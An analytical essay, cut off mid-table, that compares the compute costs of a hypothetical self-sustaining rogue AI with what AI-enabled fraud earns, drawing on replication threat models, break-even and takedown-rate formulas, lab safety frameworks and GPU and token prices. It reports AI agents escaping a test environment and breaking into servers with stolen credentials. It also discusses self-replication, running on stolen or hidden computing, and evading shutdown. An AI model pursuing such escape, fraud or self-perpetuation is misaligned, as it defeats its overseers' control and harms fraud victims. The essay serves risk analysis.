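# What a self-sustaining rogue AI would have to pay, and what AI-enabled fraud earns

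## The question, and the sums that must be kept apart

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation. Some accounts of AI risk describe one that runs on computers its developer cannot switch off, pays for those computers itself, and makes more copies of itself as its income grows. These accounts often give fraud as the likely source of the money, since criminals already commit it remotely over the internet. Whether fraud could cover the cost is largely a matter of arithmetic, but the published figures, especially those for income, measure several different things under similar names.

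Official documents mostly use the term "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way of regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has nearly the same definition, and includes cases where people passively hand over control without any resistance from the AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Developers could lose control of an AI in this sense while it still ran in their own data centre, which would be a serious problem, but the AI would have no bills because the developer would be paying for the electricity.

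The word "rogue" is in dispute. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, quotes the Columbia computer scientist Vishal Misra, who holds that the agents did what their training had rewarded and that the test environment was badly secured. The security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade called the episode negligence. This dispute matters little to the question of money, which depends on who pays for the processors. An agent that breaks into somebody's server while still running on its developer's machines doesn't have to pay for them, but an AI that fully escaped would need an income. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes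 full escape, which was still hypothetical in October 2026, from breaking into other people's computers and breaking out of confinement, which AI systems have already done.

The usual explanation for why a rogue AI would seek money, set out by Uuk and colleagues, is the thesis of instrumental convergence: a system that pursues almost any goal will tend to acquire resources and resist interference, because both help with the goal. They rate the experimental evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence and not a probability, and the models behind that evidence date from mid-2025 or earlier. The motive could also come from a human. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) imagine a developer who releases a self-funding agent for profit or as an experiment, then loses interest while the agent keeps running. The financial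 question is the same in both cases, and we can ask it without first settling how likely any AI is to end up in that position.

### Software that needs expensive machines

An AI model consists mainly of a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Ordinary program code feeds text to the model and turns its output into actions. Anyone who has the file can copy it cheaply, but running the model costs far more because every answer takes an enormous amount of calculation, which engineers call inference. Larger models need graphics processing units (GPUs) for this, specialised chips that data centres buy by the thousand and rent out by the hour.

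This makes AI self-replication quite unlike the spread of a computer virus, which can run on the spare capacity of an office PC. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, defines the act as creating a separate, running copy with equivalent functionality on a device the system can reach. For estimating costs, a copy means one running instance of the AI together with the computing power it needs. A file of weights in storage costs almost nothing, but it isn't running, so it doesn't count as a copy. *SOCK* also criticizes earlier replication experiments for giving too little consideration to computing power and the money needed to pay for it.

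John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, objects to the whole scenario because of the hardware it requires. He told Ortutay that the cleverest current models need massive data centres just to run, and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. If so, a rogue AI would have few places to run, however much money it had. The objection is weaker if the escaped model is small enough to run on modest equipment, though such a model may also be worse at fraud.

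The answer also depends on how the AI gets its weights. An open-weight model has public parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and a rogue AI built on one could download itself. A rogue AI built on a company's private model would have to copy the weights from the company's servers or rely on someone else having stolen them. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) leaves this step out of its definition of the ability to replicate autonomously, on the grounds that weights can leak and a developer needs to know what a model could do afterwards.

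Once the AI is running on hardware that its developer does not control, somebody has to pay for that hardware. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technology, told Ortutay that the AI could pay for its own service, or the people paying might not know it is there. The AI needs an income only in the first case. In the second, it has to stay undetected. "Self-sustaining" covers both cases, since it means that the AI can pay for, or otherwise obtain, everything it needs to keep running without a human sponsor.

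Qu and colleagues count processor time, storage, outside tools and software services, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts as operating costs. An agent meets their break-even condition when its expected income over a period at least equals its operating cost in that period.

But money does not remove every obstacle. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent tied to one hosting company or one account stops running when the company closes that account, however much money the agent has. Getting an account can also be hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power, although its evidence came from models from 2025 and earlier, and newer systems are much more capable.

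### How much computing is enough

"Enough to survive" might mean three very different amounts, and an argument about one of them proves little about the others.

The smallest need is to keep one copy running, which is a recurring expense. If the copy cannot pay for its next stretch of processor time, it stops, and it can resume only if the weights survive somewhere with something to restart them. Even if it can pay, a lone copy is fragile because one alert hosting company can shut it down.

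Growing to many copies is more demanding. Kinniment and colleagues considered what a system might accomplish with thousands or millions of copies, which could spend their earnings on making more copies, running faster and improving themselves. Costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of copies, apart from bulk discounts, but income may not. The thousandth copy to attempt a given fraud competes with 999 others for victims, and by then banks and police have had time to notice. Growth through fraud stalls once an extra copy brings in less than it costs. If people are trying to remove the copies, the population must also earn enough to replace those it loses.

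The largest need is to match the computing budget of a leading AI company. Such companies spend heavily on training new models and running existing ones, and training a model at the forefront takes a great many processors working together for months. Kinniment and colleagues mention that escaped copies might train more advanced successors, a possibility that can lead people to confuse surviving with rivaling the leading developers. An AI could pay for the computing to run one copy for years without coming close to matching those companies' budgets.

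### The frauds in question

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a forged or hijacked business message causes a firm to send money to a thief. *Business Email Compromise*, the standard American description, from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), also covers private victims such as house buyers. It includes cases where the criminals are after employees' tax records or other data, so not every BEC incident involves a payment.

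Pig-butchering is fraud in which someone befriends a victim over weeks and draws them into a fake investment. The name refers to fattening a hog before slaughter. FinCEN (2023), the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, describes victims who see invented profits on a screen, put in more money, and lose contact with the scammer once they have nothing left to send. FinCEN (2026) prefers the term "relationship investment scams" and says the older name came from the perpetrators.

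In deepfake impersonation, a thief uses AI-generated audio or video to pose as someone the victim knows or trusts. AARP, the American organisation for older people, gives the example of a cloned voice in a call about a relative in distress, and notes that deepfakes also appear in investment schemes. Deepfakes are a tool that thieves can use in both BEC and pig-butchering schemes, so adding a total for deepfake fraud to the totals for those schemes could count the same money twice.

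### One theft, counted four ways

Suppose a clerk at a manufacturing firm receives a message that seems to come from a supplier, and orders two transfers, of $80,000 and $20,000. Every figure in this example is invented. The firm's bank becomes suspicious and stops the smaller transfer before it leaves. The firm reports the whole $100,000 to the authorities.

So $80,000 reaches an account that the thieves control. The receiving bank freezes $30,000 of it. Of the remaining $50,000, launderers keep $15,000, and the thieves spend another $10,000 on workers, equipment and failed attempts. They are left with $25,000.

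Now suppose the thief is a rogue AI that needs processors. It deposits $5,000 in an account with a cloud company, which asks for proof of identity, receives none, and closes the account with the money still in it. The AI spends the remaining $20,000 elsewhere at $4 per GPU-hour (the use of one AI processor for one hour), which buys 5,000 GPU-hours.

| Sum | What it counts | In the invented theft |
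|---|---|---|
| Reported loss | What victims say they lost, as counted by an authority | $100,000 |
| Gross receipts | What reaches accounts or wallets that the fraudsters control | $80,000 |
| Net proceeds | What the fraudsters can spend after freezes, laundering fees, labour and other costs | $25,000 |
| Computing power obtained | The processor time that the AI actually gets | 5,000 GPU-hours |

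Dividing the reported loss by the price of a GPU-hour would give 25,000 hours, five times too many. The factor of five comes from made-up numbers, but the gaps between the sums have real causes.

The first gap exists partly because the FBI's figures for BEC count "exposed" loss, which includes attempted as well as actual loss, as an earlier edition of IC3's *Business Email Compromise* explains. Some of that money never reaches a thief. Other money arrives but then can't be moved on. IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how an FBI team asks the receiving bank to freeze an account after a victim reports a fraudulent transfer.

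Reported loss can also understate what fraudsters take in. Fraud often goes unreported, as AARP notes, and official totals leave out those losses. Pig-butchering scammers also sometimes let a victim withdraw a small amount to build confidence, according to FinCEN. A victim who sends $100,000 and gets $2,000 back has lost $98,000, but the fraudsters' gross receipts are $100,000.

A fraud run by an AI has different labour costs from one run by people. FinCEN describes pig-butchering as largely the work of criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people to contact victims, and those organisations have to house, guard and manage their workers. An AI that contacted victims itself would avoid that expense but would use processor time, which is already on its operating bill. The comparison has to count that processor time once. Leaving it out would make the fraud look free to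 run, and deducting it from the proceeds as well would make the AI look poorer than it is.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The sufficiency claim is that fraud alone could pay for a rogue AI's survival and growth. "Alone" rules out a human sponsor, honest earnings and stolen computing. "Pay for" means that the AI's own net proceeds cover its operating costs over the same period, and that it can turn the money into processor time. "Survival" means keeping one copy running. "Growth" is vaguer and could mean anything from a second copy to a computing budget like that of a leading AI company, so the claim might hold for survival but fail for growth. "Could" means the claim is about what is possible, not a prediction that any AI will try.

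If fraud did not earn enough to sustain a rogue AI, the AI might still keep going by other means, such as doing legal work or using other people's hardware.

A much weaker claim is that the fraud market is large compared with the computing bills. It can be checked by comparing those bills with what all victims lose to all fraudsters. If the losses were smaller, the sufficiency claim would fail at once. But larger losses would be far from enough to prove it, because the money goes to a whole industry of people with experience, accomplices and bank accounts. Restaurants as a group take in vastly more than the rent on any one restaurant, and restaurants still go out of business. Even if victims lost a thousand times what one copy costs to run, somebody would still have to show that a single AI could win a thousandth of that money from its competitors, keep it, and find a company willing to rent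 it the machines.

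## What the threat models say about money

Money has been part of the theory of rogue AI since July 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a threat model (an account of how a particular harm could come about) called "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. In METR's paper, Kinniment and colleagues define ARA by four abilities: making money, using money or other resources to get more computing power, installing itself on new systems and improving itself, and recognising when a strategy is failing and switching to another. They give freelance work and cybercrime as examples of ways an AI might make money, but don't rank them.

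The tests in the same paper had much less to do with money. None of the twelve tasks required an agent to earn any. One involved setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and another involved deceiving a consenting student into giving up login details. The agents often failed to open online accounts, so for most tasks the researchers gave them credentials and tested the other steps. Agents built on GPT-4 and an early Claude completed only the easiest tasks. Those results don't show what the models of late 2026 can do, but the reasoning behind the tests is less dated. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they thought were easier than ARA, so an agent that failed them could hardly manage ARA, though one that passed might still be incapable of it.

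The same reasoning underlies the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 20 evaluations. The institute worked backwards from a successful escape, using a version of fault tree analysis, in which engineers break an event down into the conditions it requires. It identified four conditions: the AI must obtain its own weights, install itself on new machines, obtain resources, and keep its access to those machines while evading human control. "Resources" here means money or computing power, so an AI that takes over other people's processors meets the requirement without earning money, whereas the 2023 definition required an AI to be able to earn. Some of the resource tasks also test whether anyone would do business with the AI, for instance by having it sign up for a cloud account or face a simple identity check.

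Other definitions leave money out. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent copying its weights, program code and software environment onto other machines without human supervision. Its experiment tests whether agents copy themselves when an automated process keeps scaling down the services they manage, and somebody else pays for the machines throughout.

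The term "rogue replication" comes from a 2024 METR post. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) says METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat class. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the term to agents that can copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown, and so become a "self-sustaining population" that outlives its original task. This definition includes agents that buy computing power as well as those that steal it.

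### The self-sovereign agent

Earning money is central again in the threat model of Qu and colleagues. Their "self-sovereign agent" is an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without needing continued human participation. They assume that the developer sets its overall goal, such as surviving or bringing in revenue, and that only its methods change. They describe four levels of independence.

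A Level 1 agent is a capable tool whose human sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment, and can stop it by ending the process or cancelling its credentials. At Level 2 the agent controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs, but it still depends on a single host or account. At Level 3 it can set up copies on other machines, pass on its keys, instructions and memory, and keep running after losing any one copy. At Level 4 it can also change its strategies, tools and code, test the changes and undo the bad ones, so it can keep operating when platforms change their rules or it loses a source of income.

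The step to Level 2 is the break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

R is everything the agent takes in over a chosen period, such as a day or a week. E[R] is its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The right-hand side splits the operating cost into inference (C_inf), outside tools and services (C_tool), server rental and storage (C_cloud), cryptocurrency transaction fees (C_tx) and waste from failed attempts (C_retry). C_inf applies whether the agent pays a model provider for each request or runs a model on GPUs.

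An AI that runs its own weights on a rented GPU server pays for inference through the server rental, so C_inf and C_cloud are largely the same cost. For fraud, R has to mean net proceeds, because the formula has no term for frozen transfers or a launderer's cut.

An expected value also doesn't show when the money arrives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraud has a 1% chance of success each day and brings in $20,000 when it works. That averages $200 a day, twice the running cost of an AI that spends $100 a day. But if the AI starts with $3,000, it can pay for only 30 days, and the chance of 30 failures in a row is about 74% (0.99 to the power of 30). So the AI would probably run out of money before its first success, even though it meets the break-even condition. Qu and colleagues allow for this by having the agent hold reserves, which it must first acquire.

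Qu and colleagues suggest that an agent pursuing steady revenue might drift into fraud because it discovers that illegal work pays substantially better than legal work, even without its developer intending it. They expect alignment training to make this less likely but not to rule it out. In support, they cite research on the use of language models for spam, phishing and other deception. That research shows that such deception happens, but not that it would earn enough to cover an AI's costs.

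They acknowledge that income is the weak point. When they wrote, in April 2026, agents still struggled with long paid jobs, and no comprehensive benchmark that they could find measured revenue and running costs together. They reply to sceptics that an agent need not be profitable at everything or all the time, because a narrow line of work or an occasional good spell could be enough. That is a fair argument that an agent could support itself, but one that relies on occasional good spells still has to pay for the bad ones, or shut down and have some way of starting again.

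### Why a profitable AI can still be shut down

Qu and colleagues call a Level 2 agent's dependence on one host its choke point. To reach Level 3 the agent has to win a race, which they write as:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The Greek letter lambda stands for a rate. New working copies must appear faster than people shut down old ones so that the line of copies can outlast the loss of any one.

The two conditions are linked because new copies cost money to set up. In an example with invented figures, an AI costs $100 a day to run and needs $300 to set up a successor, counting deposits and failed attempts. Hosting companies find and remove each copy after ten days on average. If the AI earns exactly $100 a day, it breaks even but can't pay for a successor, so no copy remains once its host closes the account.

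To replace itself once in an average lifetime of ten days, this AI must earn $130 a day, which covers its running cost of $100 a day and leaves a surplus of $300 to set up a new copy. Daily income must exceed the daily running cost plus the set-up cost divided by the average number of days a copy survives. If hosting companies start removing copies after two days, the required income rises to $250 a day, even though the price of computing hasn't changed. The break-even formula has no term for this replacement cost, unless one stretches C_retry to include it.

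Even a line of copies that is growing on average can die out by bad luck. Suppose each copy earns $145 a day. Its surplus of $45 pays for 0.15 new copies a day, while hosting companies remove 0.1. If copying and removal happen at random at those rates, a standard birth-death model gives a lone copy's line a two-thirds chance of eventually dying out (0.1 divided by 0.15). If there are ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is two thirds to the power of ten, which is under 2%. This assumes that hosting companies remove the copies independently. If all ten rent from the same company and it recognises the pattern, it can remove them all in an afternoon.

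An AI that can't pass an identity check could earn ten times its costs and still create no new copies. An AI that has a large starting balance or steals its computing power could add copies faster than it loses them for a while, without ever covering its costs.

In response to the objection about centralised control, Qu and colleagues argue that an agent can spread across providers and countries, so control affects "prevalence, not existence". But their own inequality suggests that control can affect existence too, because the population falls to zero if takedowns outpace new copies for long enough. Several of the countermeasures they propose would change one of these two rates. Monitoring for unusual automated purchases of computing would raise the takedown rate, and checks that distinguish humans from machines would slow the arrival of new copies.

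### Four designs and their bills

How much an AI has to earn depends heavily on how it gets its processors. The costs in the break-even formula differ greatly across four designs.

| | Own weights, rented machines | Text files, purchased model access | Own weights, stolen machines | Hidden inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Part of the server rental | A fee for each request | The machine's owner pays | The company pays |
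| Servers and storage | The main bill | A small server | The machine's owner pays | The company pays |
| Outside tools | The AI pays | The AI pays | The AI pays, if it uses any | Whatever the company provides |
| Transaction fees | On income and purchases | On income and purchases | Few or none | None |
| Failed attempts | Wasted rental time | Wasted requests | More chances of discovery | More chances of discovery |
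| Who can stop it | The hosting company | The model provider or the host | The machine's owner | The company |

An AI that runs its own weights on rented servers fits the sufficiency claim best. It pays for the servers by the hour whether or not it has work, but it doesn't depend on a model provider.

The text-file design is newer. Agent programs such as OpenClaw, which became popular early in 2026, store an agent's personality and instructions in a few files and send its requests to a model hosted by a company. An OpenClaw agent's files total around 50 kilobytes, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, some 20 million times as much. Such an agent could copy its files to another server in about a second. Some writers on AI safety call a hypothetical agent that copies itself this way a "personality self-replicator".

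A personality self-replicator would have very low fixed costs, since it needs only a small server, which is cheap and which some hosts provide for free. Most of its spending would be on requests to the model, which rise and fall with the amount of work it does. It could use a first-rate model without stealing any weights, but the model provider receives every request and can refuse to answer. A single refusal might not stop the agent, because it could switch to another provider, including one that hosts open-weight models. Agents introduce small changes as they copy and edit their files, and the versions that are better at raising money and spreading would become more common. People have compared the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which are expensive and hard to eradicate but don't threaten civilisation.

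An AI that runs on stolen machines avoids its largest bills. Air and colleagues had models break into deliberately vulnerable test servers and install working copies there, and report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. They contrast this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. Ten days is enough for 240 to 480 replications one after another, but that count excludes the time needed to find targets, which the test supplied. Air and colleagues say that few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and that finding ones an AI could break into is probably the main bottleneck. Detection may also take less than ten days, because an owner is more likely to notice an expensive GPU server that is suddenly busy than an intruder who is quietly reading files.

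An AI hidden inside an AI company has no bills to pay and only has to avoid notice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the danger as sabotage by systems that a company uses extensively in its own work, which might manipulate the training of their successors or the evidence about their safety. Misalignment in high-stakes settings is also the first autonomy threat in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), much of which covers the company's internal use of its models. Something similar could happen on a smaller scale at ordinary firms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a "shadow population" of agents that an organisation believes it has retired but that keep using resources without oversight.

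Stolen or hidden computing would also complicate the four-level scheme, in which agents learn to support themselves before they learn to spread. An AI on stolen machines could spread without passing through Level 2.

### Self-replication in the companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish frameworks that tie safeguards to what their models can do. Self-replication was once more prominent in both frameworks than it is now.

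Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, made ARA a threshold. A model that reached it would need the company's ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections against theft and misuse. Anthropic had adapted the idea from METR. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's version as including progress towards "accumulating resources" and surviving without human help. In October 2024 the company turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", at which it would evaluate the model further and speed up work on safeguards. According to the policy's changelog, the threshold had been a stopgap while Anthropic developed a better sense of the threats, and the company no longer thought these abilities, at the levels it first considered, required ASL-3. This judgment about safeguards leaves open whether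 an AI could earn enough to cover its costs.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, of February 2026, dropped replication from the thresholds, as Air and colleagues note. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for the automation of research. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 version, criticizes that version for covering only security, whereas the original policy covered "containment", including the risk that a model copies itself out of the company.

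OpenAI made a comparable change in April 2025. Under its framework, the company won't deploy a model that reaches a dangerous level in a "Tracked Category" until it has built adequate safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places ARA among the new "Research Categories", which cover abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI said it was working on threat models and tests for them. According to Air and colleagues, this means that replication no longer holds up a release. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks it is hopeless to defend only against dangers that can be specified in advance, and he names autonomous replication as a case where this will fail.

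OpenAI may yet revise its position. After its models broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current framework, and promised to change the framework. Two weeks later, on September 1, it was still assessing models under the existing one. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. To run on stolen machines, an AI would need much the same ability. A model that can take its own hardware may therefore face OpenAI's strictest safeguards under the cybersecurity category, but the ability to earn money and rent servers would not be enough by itself to delay a release.

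## What it costs to rent computers for one copy

An AI that runs its own weights on rented machines spends most of its money on GPUs. Its hourly GPU bill is the number of GPUs multiplied by the hourly price of each. The number depends roughly on the size of the model, but the price is harder to determine. CF Benchmarks (2026), a company that compiles price indexes, wrote in July that no single reference price was widely established for renting the H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

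### How a model's size sets the number of GPUs

A GPU works fast only on numbers held in its own memory, so the model's weights have to fit in the combined memory of the GPUs that run it. The memory the weights need is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one, commonly two. Operators often round the weights to one byte or half a byte each, which saves memory but usually makes the model's output slightly worse.

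The H100 and the larger version of its predecessor, the A100, each have 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters. At two bytes each, its weights take up 54 GB and fit on one 80 GB A100. The remaining 26 GB is needed as working memory for the text the model is processing. This need grows with the length of the text and the number of tasks in progress.

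A model with 120 billion parameters takes up 120 GB at one byte per parameter, so it needs two H100s. At half a byte per parameter it needs one, which halves the rent. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in roughly that format.

Qwen3.5 397B, a large model, has 397 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 397 GB, which would just fit on five H100s with almost no working memory left. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, which leaves 243 GB of working memory. At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 794 GB and wouldn't fit on the server.

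This model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token (a piece of text, on average somewhat shorter than a word). That makes it much faster than its size suggests, but it doesn't save memory, because the model uses a different 17 billion from one token to the next. The largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more. At half a byte each, a trillion parameters take up 500 GB, which is a tight fit for an eight-H100 server. At one byte each, they need a second server or newer GPUs with more memory.

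These calculations give only a minimum cost. A model that fits on a machine may still be too slow or not capable enough to do anything useful there, and replication experiments are a better guide to whether it can than these calculations are.

### What a GPU-hour costs

In mid-October 2026, two measures of the price of renting an H100 GPU differed by $0.79 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals from "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour on October 16. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, from 36 listings by 34 providers. The index gives more weight to large rentals, and large customers tend to get lower prices. The advertised median may include offers that nobody accepted.

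A rogue AI renting one server would probably pay closer to the advertised price of $3.53, because it would be a small, unknown customer with no bargaining power. The transaction price of $2.74 is still a good base for the calculation because people actually paid it. Using the lower price also favours the claim that an AI could afford the rent, so if the AI can't afford it at that price, it can't afford the advertised price either.

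More recent H100 prices are slightly higher than $2.74. The page for Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* also lists the firm's GPU prices, which on November 21 were $3.10 for the H100 and $1.64 for the A100. A week later, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $2.95 for the H100.

The same two sources differ much more on the B200, a newer and faster chip with more than twice the H100's memory. Silicon Data had it at $6.94 and EconoTimes at $9.52. The week between the two readings explains little of the gap. EconoTimes reported a weekly rise of 4.7%, so its figure for November 21 would have been about $9.09, still 31% above Silicon Data's. EconoTimes isn't consistently higher, since the same calculation for the H100 puts it about 7% below Silicon Data. It calls its numbers "implied" prices and doesn't explain how they were derived,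 which is a reason to trust them less.

Prices differ more between individual companies than between the indexes. In August, according to Keenable (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave charged $49.24 an hour for a server with eight H100s on demand, or $6.16 per GPU. The same server cost $19.71 an hour on "spot" terms, under which the customer rents spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice. Spot terms might suit an AI that saves its work often and can tolerate interruptions, but they would suit it less well if every interruption meant finding a new host.

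### Three machines, and the reference case

The three models need very different budgets:

| Model | Machine | Price per GPU-hour | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (27 billion parameters) | One A100 | $1.64 | $39 | $14,400 |
| Mid-sized (120 billion) | Two H100s | $2.74 | $132 | $48,000 |
| Large (397 billion) | Eight H100s | $2.74 | $526 | $192,000 |

The last row is the reference case. Eight GPUs at $2.74 each per hour cost $21.92 an hour. The AI has to pay $526.08 a day, which is about $15,800 every 30 days and $192,019 over 365 days.

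Here is the same server, or its B200 equivalent, at the other prices:

| Machine and price | Per GPU-hour | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s, CoreWeave spot | $2.46 | $473 | $173,000 |
| Eight H100s, transaction index (reference) | $2.74 | $526 | $192,000 |
| Eight H100s, Silicon Data | $3.10 | $595 | $217,000 |
| Eight H100s, median advertised | $3.53 | $678 | $247,000 |
| Eight H100s, CoreWeave on demand | $6.16 | $1,182 | $431,000 |
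| Eight B200s, Silicon Data | $6.94 | $1,332 | $486,000 |
| Eight B200s, EconoTimes | $9.52 | $1,828 | $667,000 |

The B200 rows make B200s look like a worse deal than they are, since four B200s have more memory than eight H100s. An AI that could rent just four would pay about $666 a day at Silicon Data's price, and would probably get more work done than with eight H100s. But it might not find anyone willing to rent out half a server.

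The price of an H100 server varies by a factor of about two and a half, depending on the provider and the rental terms. This is one of the smaller uncertainties in comparing costs with fraud income.

### Idle hours and busy agents

"Utilisation" can mean the share of the day the AI rents the server or the share of rented time it spends on useful work. An AI that rents the server for only twelve hours a day pays $263, but it doesn't run for the other twelve and needs a cheap machine that stays on to restart it. An AI that rents the server all day but has useful work for only half the time still pays $526, so each useful hour costs $43.84 instead of $21.92.

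The number of agents matters more. A single copy of a model can work on many tasks at once, because the GPUs can read a block of weights from memory and apply it to several pieces of text in the same step. Each task behaves like a separate agent, with its own instructions and its own history, and the agents share the rent:

cost per busy agent per day = (8 × 24 × p) ÷ (n × u)

Here p is the price of a GPU-hour, n is the number of agents the server can run at once, and u is the average share of that capacity in use.

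Memory limits n. The Qwen model leaves 243 GB free on the reference server. If we set aside about 40 GB for overheads and allow 10 GB of working memory per agent, the server has room for 20 agents. Both allowances are rough guesses. Agents that handle long documents need more memory, while some model designs need much less. Each agent costs about $26 a day if 20 share the server, $53 if 10 share it, and $526 if one runs alone.

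That is a factor of 20, compared with a factor of 2.5 for the price. A rogue AI with one server therefore has a strong reason to run many schemes in parallel, since extra agents cost almost nothing until the server's memory is full. The extra agents may not bring in more money, though.

### Buying tokens instead

An AI that consists only of text files doesn't need to rent GPUs and can instead pay a model provider for each token. Providers charge separately for input, which the model reads, and output, which it writes. Agents read far more than they write, because the model typically rereads the task's history at every step.

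To compare the two ways of paying, suppose one agent uses 20 million tokens a day, 19 million of them input and 1 million output. This is a reasonable assumption, equivalent to 2,000 steps a day with the model reading 9,500 tokens and writing 500 per step.

*CloudGPU API Pricing* (MapleHill Labs, 2026) lists what one provider charged for 16 open-weight models on November 7. Qwen3.5 397B, the model in the reference case, cost $0.54 per million input tokens and $3.24 per million output tokens. At those prices the agent would pay $13.50 a day, $10.26 for input and $3.24 for output. The same work would cost about $3 a day with gpt-oss-120b and about $69 with Kimi K3, the most expensive model on the list. Other providers were cheaper for 15 of the 16 models, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

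So a single agent can use the same model for $13.50 a day by the token or for $526 a day on its own server. The server costs more because a provider fills its servers with requests from thousands of customers, while a lone AI pays for a machine that is mostly idle. The AI would have to keep about 39 such agents busy before the server became cheaper, but by the memory estimate above, the server has room for only 20.

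On these figures, renting its own GPUs is a poor way for a rogue AI to buy computing. For the extra money, the AI gets independence from any model provider. It might also avoid the refusals that a hosted model is trained to give, although anyone can modify an open-weight model, and some providers may not look closely at what their customers do with it.

Frontier models cost more. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, discusses the firm's use of Anthropic's Claude Code and says it used billions of tokens in a week at an average of around $5 per million. At that rate the agent would cost $100 a day, a fifth of the rent on the reference server. The $5 figure is one firm's average from early 2026, and a different mix of tokens read and written would change it.

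Most customers pay far less than $5. Silicon Data's token index, which weights prices by how much people use each model, was $0.65 per million tokens on November 21. At that average price, our agent would cost $13 a day. The index had been $0.79 a week earlier, but providers may not have cut their prices, since Silicon Data explains that the index also drops when customers move to cheaper models.

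Nobody knows how many tokens a successful rogue AI would use, and 20 million a day could be much too low. As an example of heavy use, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $876,000 over a full year. The daily figure is about four and a half times the reference server's rent for a day. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

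These figures aren't the price of one copy, because a researcher may have many agents running at once and OpenAI doesn't pay list price for its own models. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* also shows how quickly such figures go out of date. But the figures do show that people with good uses for AI and plenty of access to it choose to spend far more than the minimum. An AI that wanted to do difficult work at full speed might make a similar choice, and an income that covers $526 a day would then seem far too small.

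### The smaller items

The rest of the bill consists mostly of estimates.

Keeping two spare sets of the large model's weights with other companies would take about 800 GB of storage, which would cost roughly $1 a day at an assumed three to four cents per GB per month. Moving the weights can cost more than storing them. Microsoft's cloud service Azure charges about $0.087 for each GB that leaves its network, according to a second price comparison by Keenable (2026), so sending 397 GB to a new host would cost about $35, or $3.50 a day if the AI did this every ten days. An AI built on an unmodified open-weight model could avoid the charge by downloading the weights again from a public site.

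Ordinary hosting means a small machine without GPUs that holds the agent's files and stays on when the GPU machines are off. Another $1 a day is a reasonable estimate. Even $5 a day would hardly change the total for an AI that rents a full server.

Failed attempts are harder to estimate and could be by far the largest of these items. They include servers that never work properly, tasks the AI has to restart, and deposits lost when a hosting company closes an account. If one paid hour in five produces nothing, the AI has to buy 1.25 hours for each useful hour, which adds 25% to the bill. No good measurement supports the one-in-five figure. For an AI that keeps losing access to its machines, half might be a better estimate, which would double the bill.

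With these estimates, the daily cost of each arrangement looks like this:

| Cost per day | One A100 | Two H100s | Eight H100s | Tokens, Qwen3.5 397B | Tokens, frontier model |
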